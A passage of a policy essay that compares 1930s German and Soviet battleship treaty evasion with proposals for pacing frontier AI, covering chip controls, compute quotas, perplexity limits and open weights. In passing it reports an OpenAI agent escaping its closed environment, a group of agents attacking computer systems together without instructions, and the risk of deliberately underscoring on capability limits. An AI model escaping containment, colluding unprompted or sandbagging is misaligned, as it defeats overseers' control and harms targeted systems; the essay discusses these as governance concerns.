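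The 1936 treaty's limits lasted as long as they did partly because Germany concealed the *Bismarck*'s true size. Germany was not a party to it, so an oversized German battleship entitled Britain, France or the United States to use the treaty's escape clause. If the British had known the ship's size when the treaty came into force in July 1937, they could have started that process at once, eight months before Japan led them to do so.

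### Soviet battleships on paper

The Soviet plans were further from the limits than the German ones. Vasiliev's Russian-language history of the battleships, *Lineinye korabli tipa Sovetskii Soyuz* (2006), dates the first official requirements to February 1936, when the navy wanted a ship of 55,000 tons for the Pacific and one of 35,000 for the Baltic. In May it also asked for a study of an 80,000-ton ship with 21-inch guns. The later figures below are from Rohwer.

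| Date | Battleships planned | Size of each (tons) | Within 35,000 tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1937 | 8 large, 16 small | At least 41,500; 26,400 | 16 of 24 |
| August 1937 | 6 large, 14 smaller | 57,000; 48,000 | None |
| August 1939 | 15 | 59,150 | None |

The Soviet government signed its agreement with Britain on 17 July 1937, between the dates in the first two rows. Two-thirds of the battleships it planned two months earlier would have been legal under the agreement, but none of those it planned less than a month after signing would have been. On 4 July, Stalin had agreed to enlarge the bigger type to about 56,000 tons, while the agreement Maisky signed set a limit of 35,000.

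The Far Eastern exception cannot account for all twenty battleships in the August 1937 plan. If the Soviet Union had sent 35 per cent of them to the Pacific, the share it had decided on in 1936, about thirteen would have gone to fleets where the ordinary limit applied.

The plans stayed within some of the limits. The August 1937 programme also included ten 23,000-ton ships with 10-inch guns, which the navy called heavy cruisers. Under the agreement they counted as capital ships, and their guns were just large enough to be legal. The battlecruisers that replaced them in January 1938 were to displace 35,240 metric tons, slightly less than 35,000 British tons. It is unclear whether the designers were aiming at the treaty figures. Rohwer attributes the change to the size and armament of the *Scharnhorst*.

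The battleships are much stronger evidence of Soviet bad faith than the cruisers Hauner cites. He writes that the agreement banned new Soviet cruisers until 1943 and that Moscow signed it knowing it was already in breach. But the ban covered only heavy cruisers, and Britain had accepted the Soviet ones.

### The attempt to buy a battleship in America

While Soviet designers were at work, Soviet agents were trying to buy a battleship abroad. Sam Carp, an American businessman who said he was Molotov's brother-in-law, testified to a Congressional committee in 1939 that Moscow had commissioned him in 1936 to spend $100 million on battleships and other equipment (Papers Past's *Soviet Warships*). By December 1937, according to a memorandum in U.S. State Department papers, his company wanted one contract for a complete battleship built in the United States and another for plans, armour and guns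 to assemble a ship in the Soviet Union.

The American government did not forbid the sale, but its navy made it very difficult. Admiral Leahy, the chief of naval operations, explained that the Bethlehem company would not sign because it could not supply the plans or the armour without constant help from the Navy Department (U.S. State Department). The naval architect William Gibbs drew up plans after officials hinted that the government would welcome them, but he hesitated to sign a contract with Carp, partly because some naval officers opposed the deal (U.S. State Department). In June 1938 Stalin walked in unannounced on a meeting with the American ambassador to press the matter himself. According to Hauner, he was willing to pay Russia's prerevolutionary debts to get the ship.

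The ship's size is important here, but the evidence for it is thin. Warshipsresearch (2011), a naval history blog, says that Gibbs's firm reported a request at the end of 1937 for a ship of 62,000 tons with 18-inch guns. In 1938 the firm said that only 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns were realistic. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Maritime Book Review* (2008) also gives 45,000 tons for the plans that emerged. The talks ended in the autumn of 1939, after the Soviet invasion of Poland according to the review, or of Finland according to Hauner.

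If the figure of 62,000 tons is right, the Soviet Union asked for a ship 27,000 tons over the limit within six months of accepting that limit. The United States could not have built the ship without breaking the 1936 treaty, which also barred its yards from building oversized ships for foreign customers. But this would have been a poor way to cheat, because hundreds of American officials and shipbuilders would have known the ship's dimensions, and the agreement required Moscow to send Britain full particulars of any ship it bought. A Soviet diplomat could also have argued that the ship was for the Pacific, where Japan was rumoured to be building battleships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons.

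The purchase attempt is therefore good evidence that Stalin wanted very large battleships quickly, but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive Britain. The ships he ordered at home are a better guide to whether he did.

### The ceiling rises to 45,000 tons

By early 1938 the parties to the 1936 treaty strongly suspected that Japan was building ships of more than 35,000 tons. In February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan refused. The escape clause required proof of an oversized ship. The three governments had none, but they treated the refusal as sufficient.

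Navy General Board, a naval history site, dates the start of their consultations to 31 March. The Americans wanted a new limit of at least 45,000 tons, partly because their navy wanted faster battleships than the ones it had just designed. Its sketches for such a ship began at just over 49,000 tons. Britain wanted a lower limit. On 30 June, just after the three-month waiting period ended, the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches.

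Duff Cooper told the Commons that day that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure on which the governments could agree (Hansard (1938)). He said Britain would not for the present build any battleship above 40,000 tons, and he hoped the other European naval powers would show the same restraint. Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day, and Duff Cooper confirmed that its 35 per cent ratio would not change. He was still waiting for a reply from Moscow.

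The Anglo-Soviet protocol followed on 6 July and took effect at once. The Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reported the same limits of 45,000 tons and 16 inches. Without it, the Soviet Union would have remained bound to 35,000 tons in European waters until it used its own escape clause, while Germany could build ships 10,000 tons larger.

The escape clause worked better than its critics had expected. It could have ended the limit on battleship size altogether, but the governments negotiated a higher limit in three months. They chose the figure without knowing how large Japan's new battleships would be, and the *Yamato* was more than a third larger than the new limit allowed.

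The change also made the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* legal in size before Germany had launched either of them, but it did not correct the false figures Germany had given.

### Late and false Soviet notices

The Soviet Union laid the keel of its first new battleship, the *Sovetskii Soyuz*, at Leningrad in July 1938, within weeks of signing the protocol. It had approved a design in February. The finished ship would have displaced 59,150 metric tons (about 58,200 British tons), 29 per cent over even the new limit.

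Britain should have received the ship's particulars by the middle of March. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Technical data of the heavy cruiser designs and the battlecruiser*, the Soviet government sent them on 5 September and gave a displacement of 44,190 tons. Hauner describes an Admiralty complaint that Soviet yards had laid down twenty-six ships in 1938, including capital ships, and Moscow had declined to report them until 1 November. The dates may differ because the September notice covered only the battleships, or because the Admiralty was counting from a fuller return. On either date, the keel had already been laid. The Admiralty considered the delay deliberate and called it wholesale evasion.

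The declared figure was just below the limit, much as Germany's had been. The Soviet Union had less excuse for understating the tonnage. Japan really had exceeded the limits, so the Far Eastern exception allowed Moscow to declare a 58,000-ton ship openly, provided it would serve in the Pacific. Moscow may not have wanted to promise to keep the ship out of the Baltic, but secrecy is at least as likely an explanation. Stalin kept details of the battleships even from his own fleet commanders, so he was unlikely to share them with the British.

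The Soviet Union laid down four oversized battleships, but none went to sea. It cancelled one in October 1940 because of serious faults in its construction and stopped work on the others after the German invasion.

### Germany ends the quota and keeps the limits

Hitler announced the end of the 1935 naval agreement in a speech to the Reichstag on 28 April 1939. The formal memorandum is dated the previous day. It ended the 35 per cent quota, the 1937 declaration on how the quota would work, and Part III of the 1937 agreement, which required the two governments to exchange information. WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1939) shows that the limits on individual ships were to remain in force. Germany presented this as its contribution to preventing an unlimited naval race.

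Germany's stated reason was political. Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence four weeks earlier, and in the memorandum Germany accused Britain of a policy of encirclement, which it said had removed the basis of the agreement. Chamberlain told the Commons on 8 May that Germany had not consulted Britain first (Hansard (1939)).

In its reply of 23 June, reproduced by World War II Database, Britain made three main points. The agreements had no provision for one party to end them alone. Limits on ships would not create confidence without the exchange of information. And without the quota, which had held Germany to five heavy cruisers, nobody could tell how many it might build. Britain asked Germany to confirm that it would now keep to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. Britain had also been sending Berlin forecasts of its own future strength so that Germany could make full use of its 35 per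 cent, and it now cancelled them.

The second point was the strongest, because a limit on size meant little if Germany did not have to state the size of its ships. By keeping the limit, Germany could appear moderate while giving up almost nothing. In July 1939 it laid down the first of a new class of battleships of more than 50,000 tons, well over the limit it had said in April it would respect.

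### Whether the agreements changed anyone's plans

It is fairly clear that industry constrained the Soviet battleship programme far more than the agreement did. The ships grew steadily before and after the signing, and the government made its largest move away from the limits in the weeks around it. Hauner notes that Soviet factories could not yet produce or test 16-inch guns, and that in 1940 the battleships alone took almost a third of the defence budget.

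The limits on individual ships had little effect on Germany, but the quota may have had some. Raeder's testimony suggests that the prospect of an agreement with Britain delayed the *Scharnhorst*'s third turret, though he was on trial and had reason to stress Hitler's caution. Germany also used the quota's procedures when they suited it, giving notice in December 1938 that it would build up to parity with Britain in submarines, as the 1935 agreement allowed.

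Whether the quota kept the German fleet small is much less certain. According to a British assessment quoted in Knowledge (XXG)'s *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, Germany was unlikely to exceed its quota by much for some years because it lacked raw materials and foreign exchange, and its army and air force came first. The agreement still had value, according to the assessment, because ending it would leave Britain uncertain of Germany's intentions.

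The quota became a real obstacle only in January 1939, when Hitler approved a building plan that included six of the 50,000-ton battleships. Under a 35 per cent ratio, Germany would have been allowed those six alone only if Britain had about 860,000 tons of battleships. Germany denounced the quota three months later. Britain's guarantee to Poland explains the timing, but Germany would soon have had to abandon either the plan or the quota anyway.

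In 1937 Germany also bargained for a smaller concession, a fourth and fifth heavy cruiser, but it never completed either ship. In February 1940 it sold the fifth, the unfinished *Lützow*, to the Soviet Union.

### Strategy, appeasement or empty form

Historians disagree mainly about why Britain wanted these agreements. In *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935*, Hines Hall (1976) lists several explanations of the 1935 agreement. Some writers treat it as the beginning of appeasement or as an attempt to win Hitler's favour at France's expense. Others see it as part of a general system of naval limits that Britain never managed to complete.

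Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39*, argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Germany was more rational and complex than earlier historians had thought. On his account, the Admiralty wanted Germany to build a conventional, balanced fleet, which the Royal Navy knew how to defeat. It was more afraid of a fleet of submarines and fast raiders designed to attack merchant shipping. Applying the 35 per cent ratio to each category of ship served that purpose by encouraging Germany to build a small copy of the British fleet. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises a further part of Maiolo's argument, that Hitler ignored his naval staff and so gave Britain an advantage.

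The best evidence for Maiolo's reading would be Admiralty papers from before June 1935 showing what kind of German fleet Britain preferred, and later ones showing that Britain used German notices to plan its own building. The outcome fits the reading reasonably well. Germany entered the war with 57 submarines, fewer than half of them suited to the Atlantic, and had put much of its naval steel into large surface ships. But Raeder and Hitler both wanted battleships already, so German plans from before the agreement would have to show a different fleet before the outcome could be credited to the treaty. The submarine allowance is also a problem for Maiolo's reading, because Britain was most generous over the type of vessel that most threatened its trade.

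Chatfield's support for the 1935 agreement is evidence that ministers did not overrule the navy. The Admiralty also seems to have been honestly mistaken about the *Bismarck*'s real size, so the government was probably not keeping quiet about officers' suspicions to avoid offending Berlin. Both points weaken the case for appeasement. Another post on Weapons and Warfare calls the agreement folly because Germany could concentrate a small modern fleet while Britain's older ships had to cover the world, but Britain would have had the same problem without an agreement.

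Some people considered the 1937 agreements an empty formality from the start. The Spectator (1937) welcomed them but thought it an affectation to call them a serious contribution to disarmament. The Soviet agreement was close to worthless as a limit, judged by whether building plans changed after it was signed. Hauner thinks Moscow valued it instead for giving the Soviet Union an appearance of respectability and its first recognition as a naval power.

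The German agreement achieved a little more, because the two governments exchanged forecasts and notices under it until April 1939. These gave Britain a roughly correct count of the large German ships under construction, although the stated weights were false. The Admiralty was deciding how many battleships to order, so the number of German ships mattered more to it than an error of 6,000 tons in each.

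## What the naval cases imply for bringing outsiders into AI rules

Some plans for limiting artificial intelligence would start with the leading developers and bring in everyone else later, much as the Washington treaty started with five navies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an American company and one of the world's leading AI developers, sets out one such plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on how fast to advance. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps don't have to follow that order strictly, and Anthropic has committed itself only to the first.

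Starting AI rules with the leaders makes sense only if they can hold back while outsiders remain unbound. The outsiders must also be far enough behind to leave time for a wider agreement, and there must be terms the outsiders will accept.

The naval powers could limit their own fleets in 1922 because they were so far ahead of other navies. Leaving aside Russia and Germany, the five signatories had about nine times as much modern battleship tonnage as the navies outside the treaty, and in 1924 none of those navies was building more. By 1936 Germany was rearming, and the British Cabinet refused to ratify a new treaty until Germany accepted its limits. At Rome in 1924, the League failed to find terms that the outside navies would accept. Britain agreed terms with Germany and the Soviet Union in 1937, but both countries broke them.

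### Holding back alone

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), America's leading developers were coming to believe in July that AI progress might have to slow, but that no laboratory could accept slowing down alone. Similarly, according to a report described in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a complete pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification. In practice, this means both the United States and China would have to take part.

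Companies have nevertheless held back alone for short periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was running it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to help improve the next.

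Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of that, which suggests roughly how long it thinks it can wait while its rivals don't have to. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the news, although they had been low the week before and may have been recovering anyway.

The naval powers found restraint easier because it saved them money. Each battleship Britain gave up in 1922 would have cost about £10 million and earned nothing. A company that delays an AI model saves some computing costs but may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait.

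### How much time a lead buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If that gap still holds, and American companies slow to half their normal pace while Chinese companies keep to theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up after fourteen months. By then the Americans would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been, giving them seven extra months to work on safety.

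Slowing down more gently does not lengthen the delay. At three-quarters of the normal pace, the Americans keep their lead for 28 months but still gain only seven months of delay. In general, if the lead is *L* months, the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their normal pace and the outsiders move at a fraction *r* of that pace, the outsiders catch up after *L* / (*r* − *s*) months. The delay by then is *L*(1 − *s*) / (*r* − *s*), which equals *L* when *r* is 1, whatever the value of *s*.

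| Leaders' pace | Outsiders' pace | Months until outsiders catch up | Months of delay gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 100% | 28 | 7 |
| 50% | 100% | 14 | 7 |
| 50% | 75% | 28 | 14 |
| 50% | 60% | 70 | 35 |

Leaders who want to stay ahead cannot gain more time than their lead unless the outsiders slow down too. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", which is more than a seven-month lead allows. The outsiders would slow down somewhat automatically, though nobody knows by how much, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and train their own models on the output of the leaders' models.

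The lead may also be longer than seven months, since that figure compares only released models. In an October interview with POLITICO, which 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarises in Chinese, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's best unreleased models were far stronger than any Chinese company's best. Altman has an interest in saying so, and is unlikely to know what Chinese companies have not released. But the leading American companies do have stronger models that they have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, lists three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of anything the company has made public.

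The naval powers had more warning. A modern battleship took about three years to deliver, and foreign attachés could at least count the hulls.

### Who has joined what

| Arrangement | Inside | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, as of August 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta and the large Chinese developers |
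| US government testing before release | Google, Microsoft and xAI; OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements of 2024 | Chinese developers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six AI companies | All others |

The EU code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still covers it, because the Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based. Most developers want European customers, so the EU can bind them without their signature. The naval powers had similar leverage only over countries that ordered ships from them, and in 1922 they made very little use of it. The EU's leverage is also limited, since a Chinese company that served only China could ignore the Act.

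*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had made a more ambitious request, asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta, the company that refused the EU code. But an employee's signature doesn't commit a company, just as the naval experts at Rome could not commit their governments.

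OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that laboratories limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Hughes, by contrast, opened the Washington conference by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. Until OpenAI names a figure, other companies cannot tell what they would be giving up.

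Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its results on the measure OpenAI had suggested and offered to work on shared measures, but saw several drawbacks in using this one as a limit. Each company now has the other's figures, roughly as governments did in the 1920s through the League's *Armaments Year-Book*.

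### Treaties and how countries would join them

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Once it is in force, the Council's ministers may invite a country that took no part in drafting it to join, but only if every existing party consents. This is much stricter than the 1922 treaty on submarines and poison gas, which any state could join by depositing a document. The veto is a little odd in a convention that deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on any country's AI. A veto makes sense in a treaty of quotas, where each newcomer's quota affects its neighbours.

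*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available. It sets ceilings on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training and checks compliance by tracking AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system.

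This reverses Amodei's order, because it puts the most important outsider in the founding group. If the two governments agreed, many of the remaining countries would depend on coalition members for chips, much as Chile had depended on British shipyards. But the hardest negotiation would come first, and nothing would happen until it succeeded. Britain, France and the United States faced a similar problem in 1936 and 1937, when their own treaty was delayed for more than a year while they waited for Germany and the Soviet Union.

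### Terms that outsiders might accept

In 1922 the League's officers asked nine countries for restraint and offered them nothing in return, and two years later the quotas had to rise. American proposals to China have the same weakness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the rules that keep the best chips out of China. China would have to accept limits on its models while the United States kept its advantage in chips. Japan accepted an inferior quota in 1922, but in exchange the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. The closest equivalent would be to sell China more chips, which would shorten the lead that gives the United States time to negotiate.

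Altman, the head of OpenAI, would ask less of outsiders. According to 虎嗅网, he wants limits and testing only for frontier models, and opposes licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happen as a result. Most companies could accept this as easily as Denmark accepted a limit of 35,000 tons. A company that caught up would find it harder to accept, because the limit would then restrict what it could build. The Soviet Union signed a limit on battleships in July 1937, before it had laid any down, and within a month it planned twenty that exceeded the limit.

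Outsiders may also suspect that the leaders are protecting their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Argentina's neighbours had a similar suspicion at Santiago, where Argentina proposed a ceiling just above its own fleet. A proposer's self-interest does not make a limit wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone other than the leading company to choose the limit for AI.

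The United States and China have found it easier to agree on exchanging information. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline, like the notice Greece and Turkey promised each other in 1930, doesn't require either side to accept a rank.

### Chip controls and the shipyards

Chip controls are the closest AI parallel to the naval powers' control over foreign orders for warships. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and most of those chips are American designs made in Taiwan, so the United States can restrict who buys them.

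The first version of the American chip export rules, from October 2022, had the same gap as Article XV of the Washington treaty. It restricted each chip's performance but not the number sold. Nvidia made slower versions for China, and customers could order as many as they could pay for. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States restricted those chips too in October 2023, but the naval powers never closed the gap in Article XV.

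The naval comparison fails most clearly on smuggling, because a dreadnought was too large to smuggle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the evidence is poor. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country's data centre without importing anything.

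Suppliers' own interests also weaken the controls. The British Admiralty liked foreign orders because they kept British yards busy. In the same month as the smuggling case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in that case, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Altman's more basic objection is that the finished model can travel over a network, so blocking hardware will not solve the problem in the long run. He is right that a model can be copied this way, but the developer needs chips to train it and users need chips to run it. Even leaky controls can be worth having, because on the figures in the table of delays, slowing Chinese companies to three-quarters of their normal pace would double the time the leaders gained, from seven months to fourteen.

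### Quotas of computing power

Governments could give each country or company a quota of computing power based on what it has now. This would be simpler than judging anyone's needs, but it would freeze the American lead. A country with no large data centres would be in the same position as Poland in 1922. Companies that expected a freeze would also have a reason to buy chips before it took effect.

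A naval quota had an advantage over a computing quota because a ton of battleship was worth roughly as much in 1930 as in 1922, whereas developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. A quota that held a company back this year might hardly restrict it two years later, so the members would have to keep lowering it and renegotiate each time.

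A compute threshold for each training run becomes outdated in the same way. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and many took far less. Some of them advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models, just as Article XV would have allowed every battleship that South American countries ever ordered.

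### A ceiling on each model

OpenAI's suggested measure avoids this problem because it is based on the model instead of the computing power behind it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Researchers often report loss instead, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

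A limit on perplexity would be the same for every company, like the Washington treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per capital ship, so no company would have to accept a lower rank. Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity, just as the treaty had to specify what counted towards a ship's weight. They would need a common test text and a common way to count its length, because their models divide text into pieces of different lengths.

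Perplexity also describes only the first of two stages of training. Companies first train a model on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, the 35,000-ton limit counted the weight of a ship's armour and engines but not their quality, so a navy could build a better ship of the same size.

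Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could game it. Companies now want their models to score well, but a company whose model exceeded the limit would want it to score badly. Germany had a similar incentive to understate when it declared the 41,000-ton *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons. The Admiralty could not weigh the *Bismarck*, and outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access, as several American companies have agreed to do for the US government.

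A limit on each model also would not restrict how many copies of it run at once. The 1936 treaty likewise limited each ship but not the number of ships, though this gap may matter more for AI. One of the two events that convinced Amodei to call for slower progress was an attack on computer systems by a large group of OpenAI's agents, which acted together without instructions to do so. A limit on each model would not have restricted the size of that group.

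### Notice of training runs

Under the 1936 treaty, a government had to send the other parties a ship's particulars at least four months before laying the keel. The closest AI practice comes much later. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies will give the US Commerce Department early versions of their models so it can test their capabilities and security before release. The equivalent for ships would have been an inspection after launching. Testing before release doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

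Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply after training and before the company uses the model to improve its successor. It is shorter than the naval wait of 120 days, but it is a far heavier restriction because models change much faster than battleships did. A wait also has to be long enough for someone to make use of it. The 120 days gave Britain time to design a response to a new German cruiser. Fourteen days may be enough to finish a set of tests, but hardly enough to fix the problems they reveal.

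AI rules could allow considerably better checking than the naval agreements did. Neither of the 1937 agreements let Britain send anyone into a German or Soviet shipyard, and both governments lied about the size of their battleships. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and Amodei says the White House accord recommends similar steps to others. He cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires it, and no such law applies to both American and Chinese laboratories.

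Notices also have to reach the people who need them. Germany and the Soviet Union each reported only to Britain, which could not pass most of the information on. Similarly, China does not learn about tests that American companies report only to the US government, so those tests are unlikely to make it slow down.

### Escape clauses

Some companies' safety policies already have escape clauses that an outsider can trigger. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed something similar. The 1936 treaty likewise required a party to explain how far it would exceed the limits and why.

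One careless company could therefore release the careful ones from their promises, even if its model did not directly threaten them. The naval agreements had the same fault, but they required each government to wait three months after giving notice. Company policies set no fixed waiting period, so a chain of releases that would have taken the navies seven months could take weeks.

The parties to the 1936 treaty handled their one real test fairly well, because they raised the limit on battleships instead of abolishing it. AI companies could copy this by agreeing in advance to move together to a specified higher limit if an outsider passes the current one. OpenAI's November proposal would let limits loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve. An outsider passing the limit would not improve either, so the companies would need a separate rule for that case.

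Proving that an outsider had exceeded a limit would also be difficult. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States had to act on Japan's refusal to answer, because they had no evidence of the *Yamato*'s size. A laboratory that refused to disclose its model's loss might be hiding a breakthrough or protecting its business, and its rivals would have a commercial reason to assume the worst.

### Models that anyone can download

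Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may be the hardest outsiders to bring in. Anyone with the weights can copy the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese laboratories' models are now the global default for developers who want such a model.

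The Washington treaty's most effective rule on outsiders was its ban on transferring warships. Publishing an AI model's weights amounts to transferring the model to every country at once, and the developer cannot take it back.

This also rules out regional exceptions like the one that saved the 1937 agreement with the Soviet Union. Moscow could promise to keep its oversized ships in the Pacific, and Germany could at least notice if one arrived in the Baltic. A Chinese laboratory allowed to exceed a limit because of a local rival could not promise to keep its model in one region if anyone could download it.

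Limits that cover only the frontier would deliberately leave many downloadable models unrestricted. If the American companies stopped at an agreed limit and the Chinese ones kept going, a downloadable model would reach that limit about seven months later, based on Epoch AI's average lag. After that, safeguards inside the leading companies would matter much less, because people could get the same abilities without them. The leading companies would have had those seven months to help everyone else prepare, for example by repairing software that such a model could attack.

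Open models have two features that help a regulator. First, anyone with enough chips can test a published model, at least in the form the developer released, whereas Britain never learned the *Bismarck*'s true weight from the German notices. Second, running millions of copies takes a lot of computing power, even though making them takes little. Chip controls and rules for data centres could therefore still restrict large-scale use, though they would do little about a small group that needed only a few copies.

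If Chinese companies agreed to stop publishing weights, they would give up the part of the market where they lead. They might more readily agree to delay publication for a fixed period so that outsiders can test the models. A delay is also more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model after release.

### Arms control as a guide to AI

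Researchers who look to arms control for lessons have mostly studied nuclear weapons. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The record of the 1937 agreements supports this emphasis on verification. In a 2022 study of AI and arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth list the number of countries that must cooperate as one of the factors that decide whether an agreement is feasible. That favours starting with a small group of leading countries, as long as the group also includes every country that could soon catch up.

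The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the approach behind most of these plans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments cannot keep AI from spreading, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. They think that trying to stop the spread would concentrate power in a few companies, and they would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

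Their case is strongest for models some way behind the frontier, and the spread of Chinese open models supports it. It is weaker for new frontier models, which need large numbers of chips and which only a few companies can build. The two approaches are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because if a lead gains only a few months, the leaders need other people to spend those months on defences.
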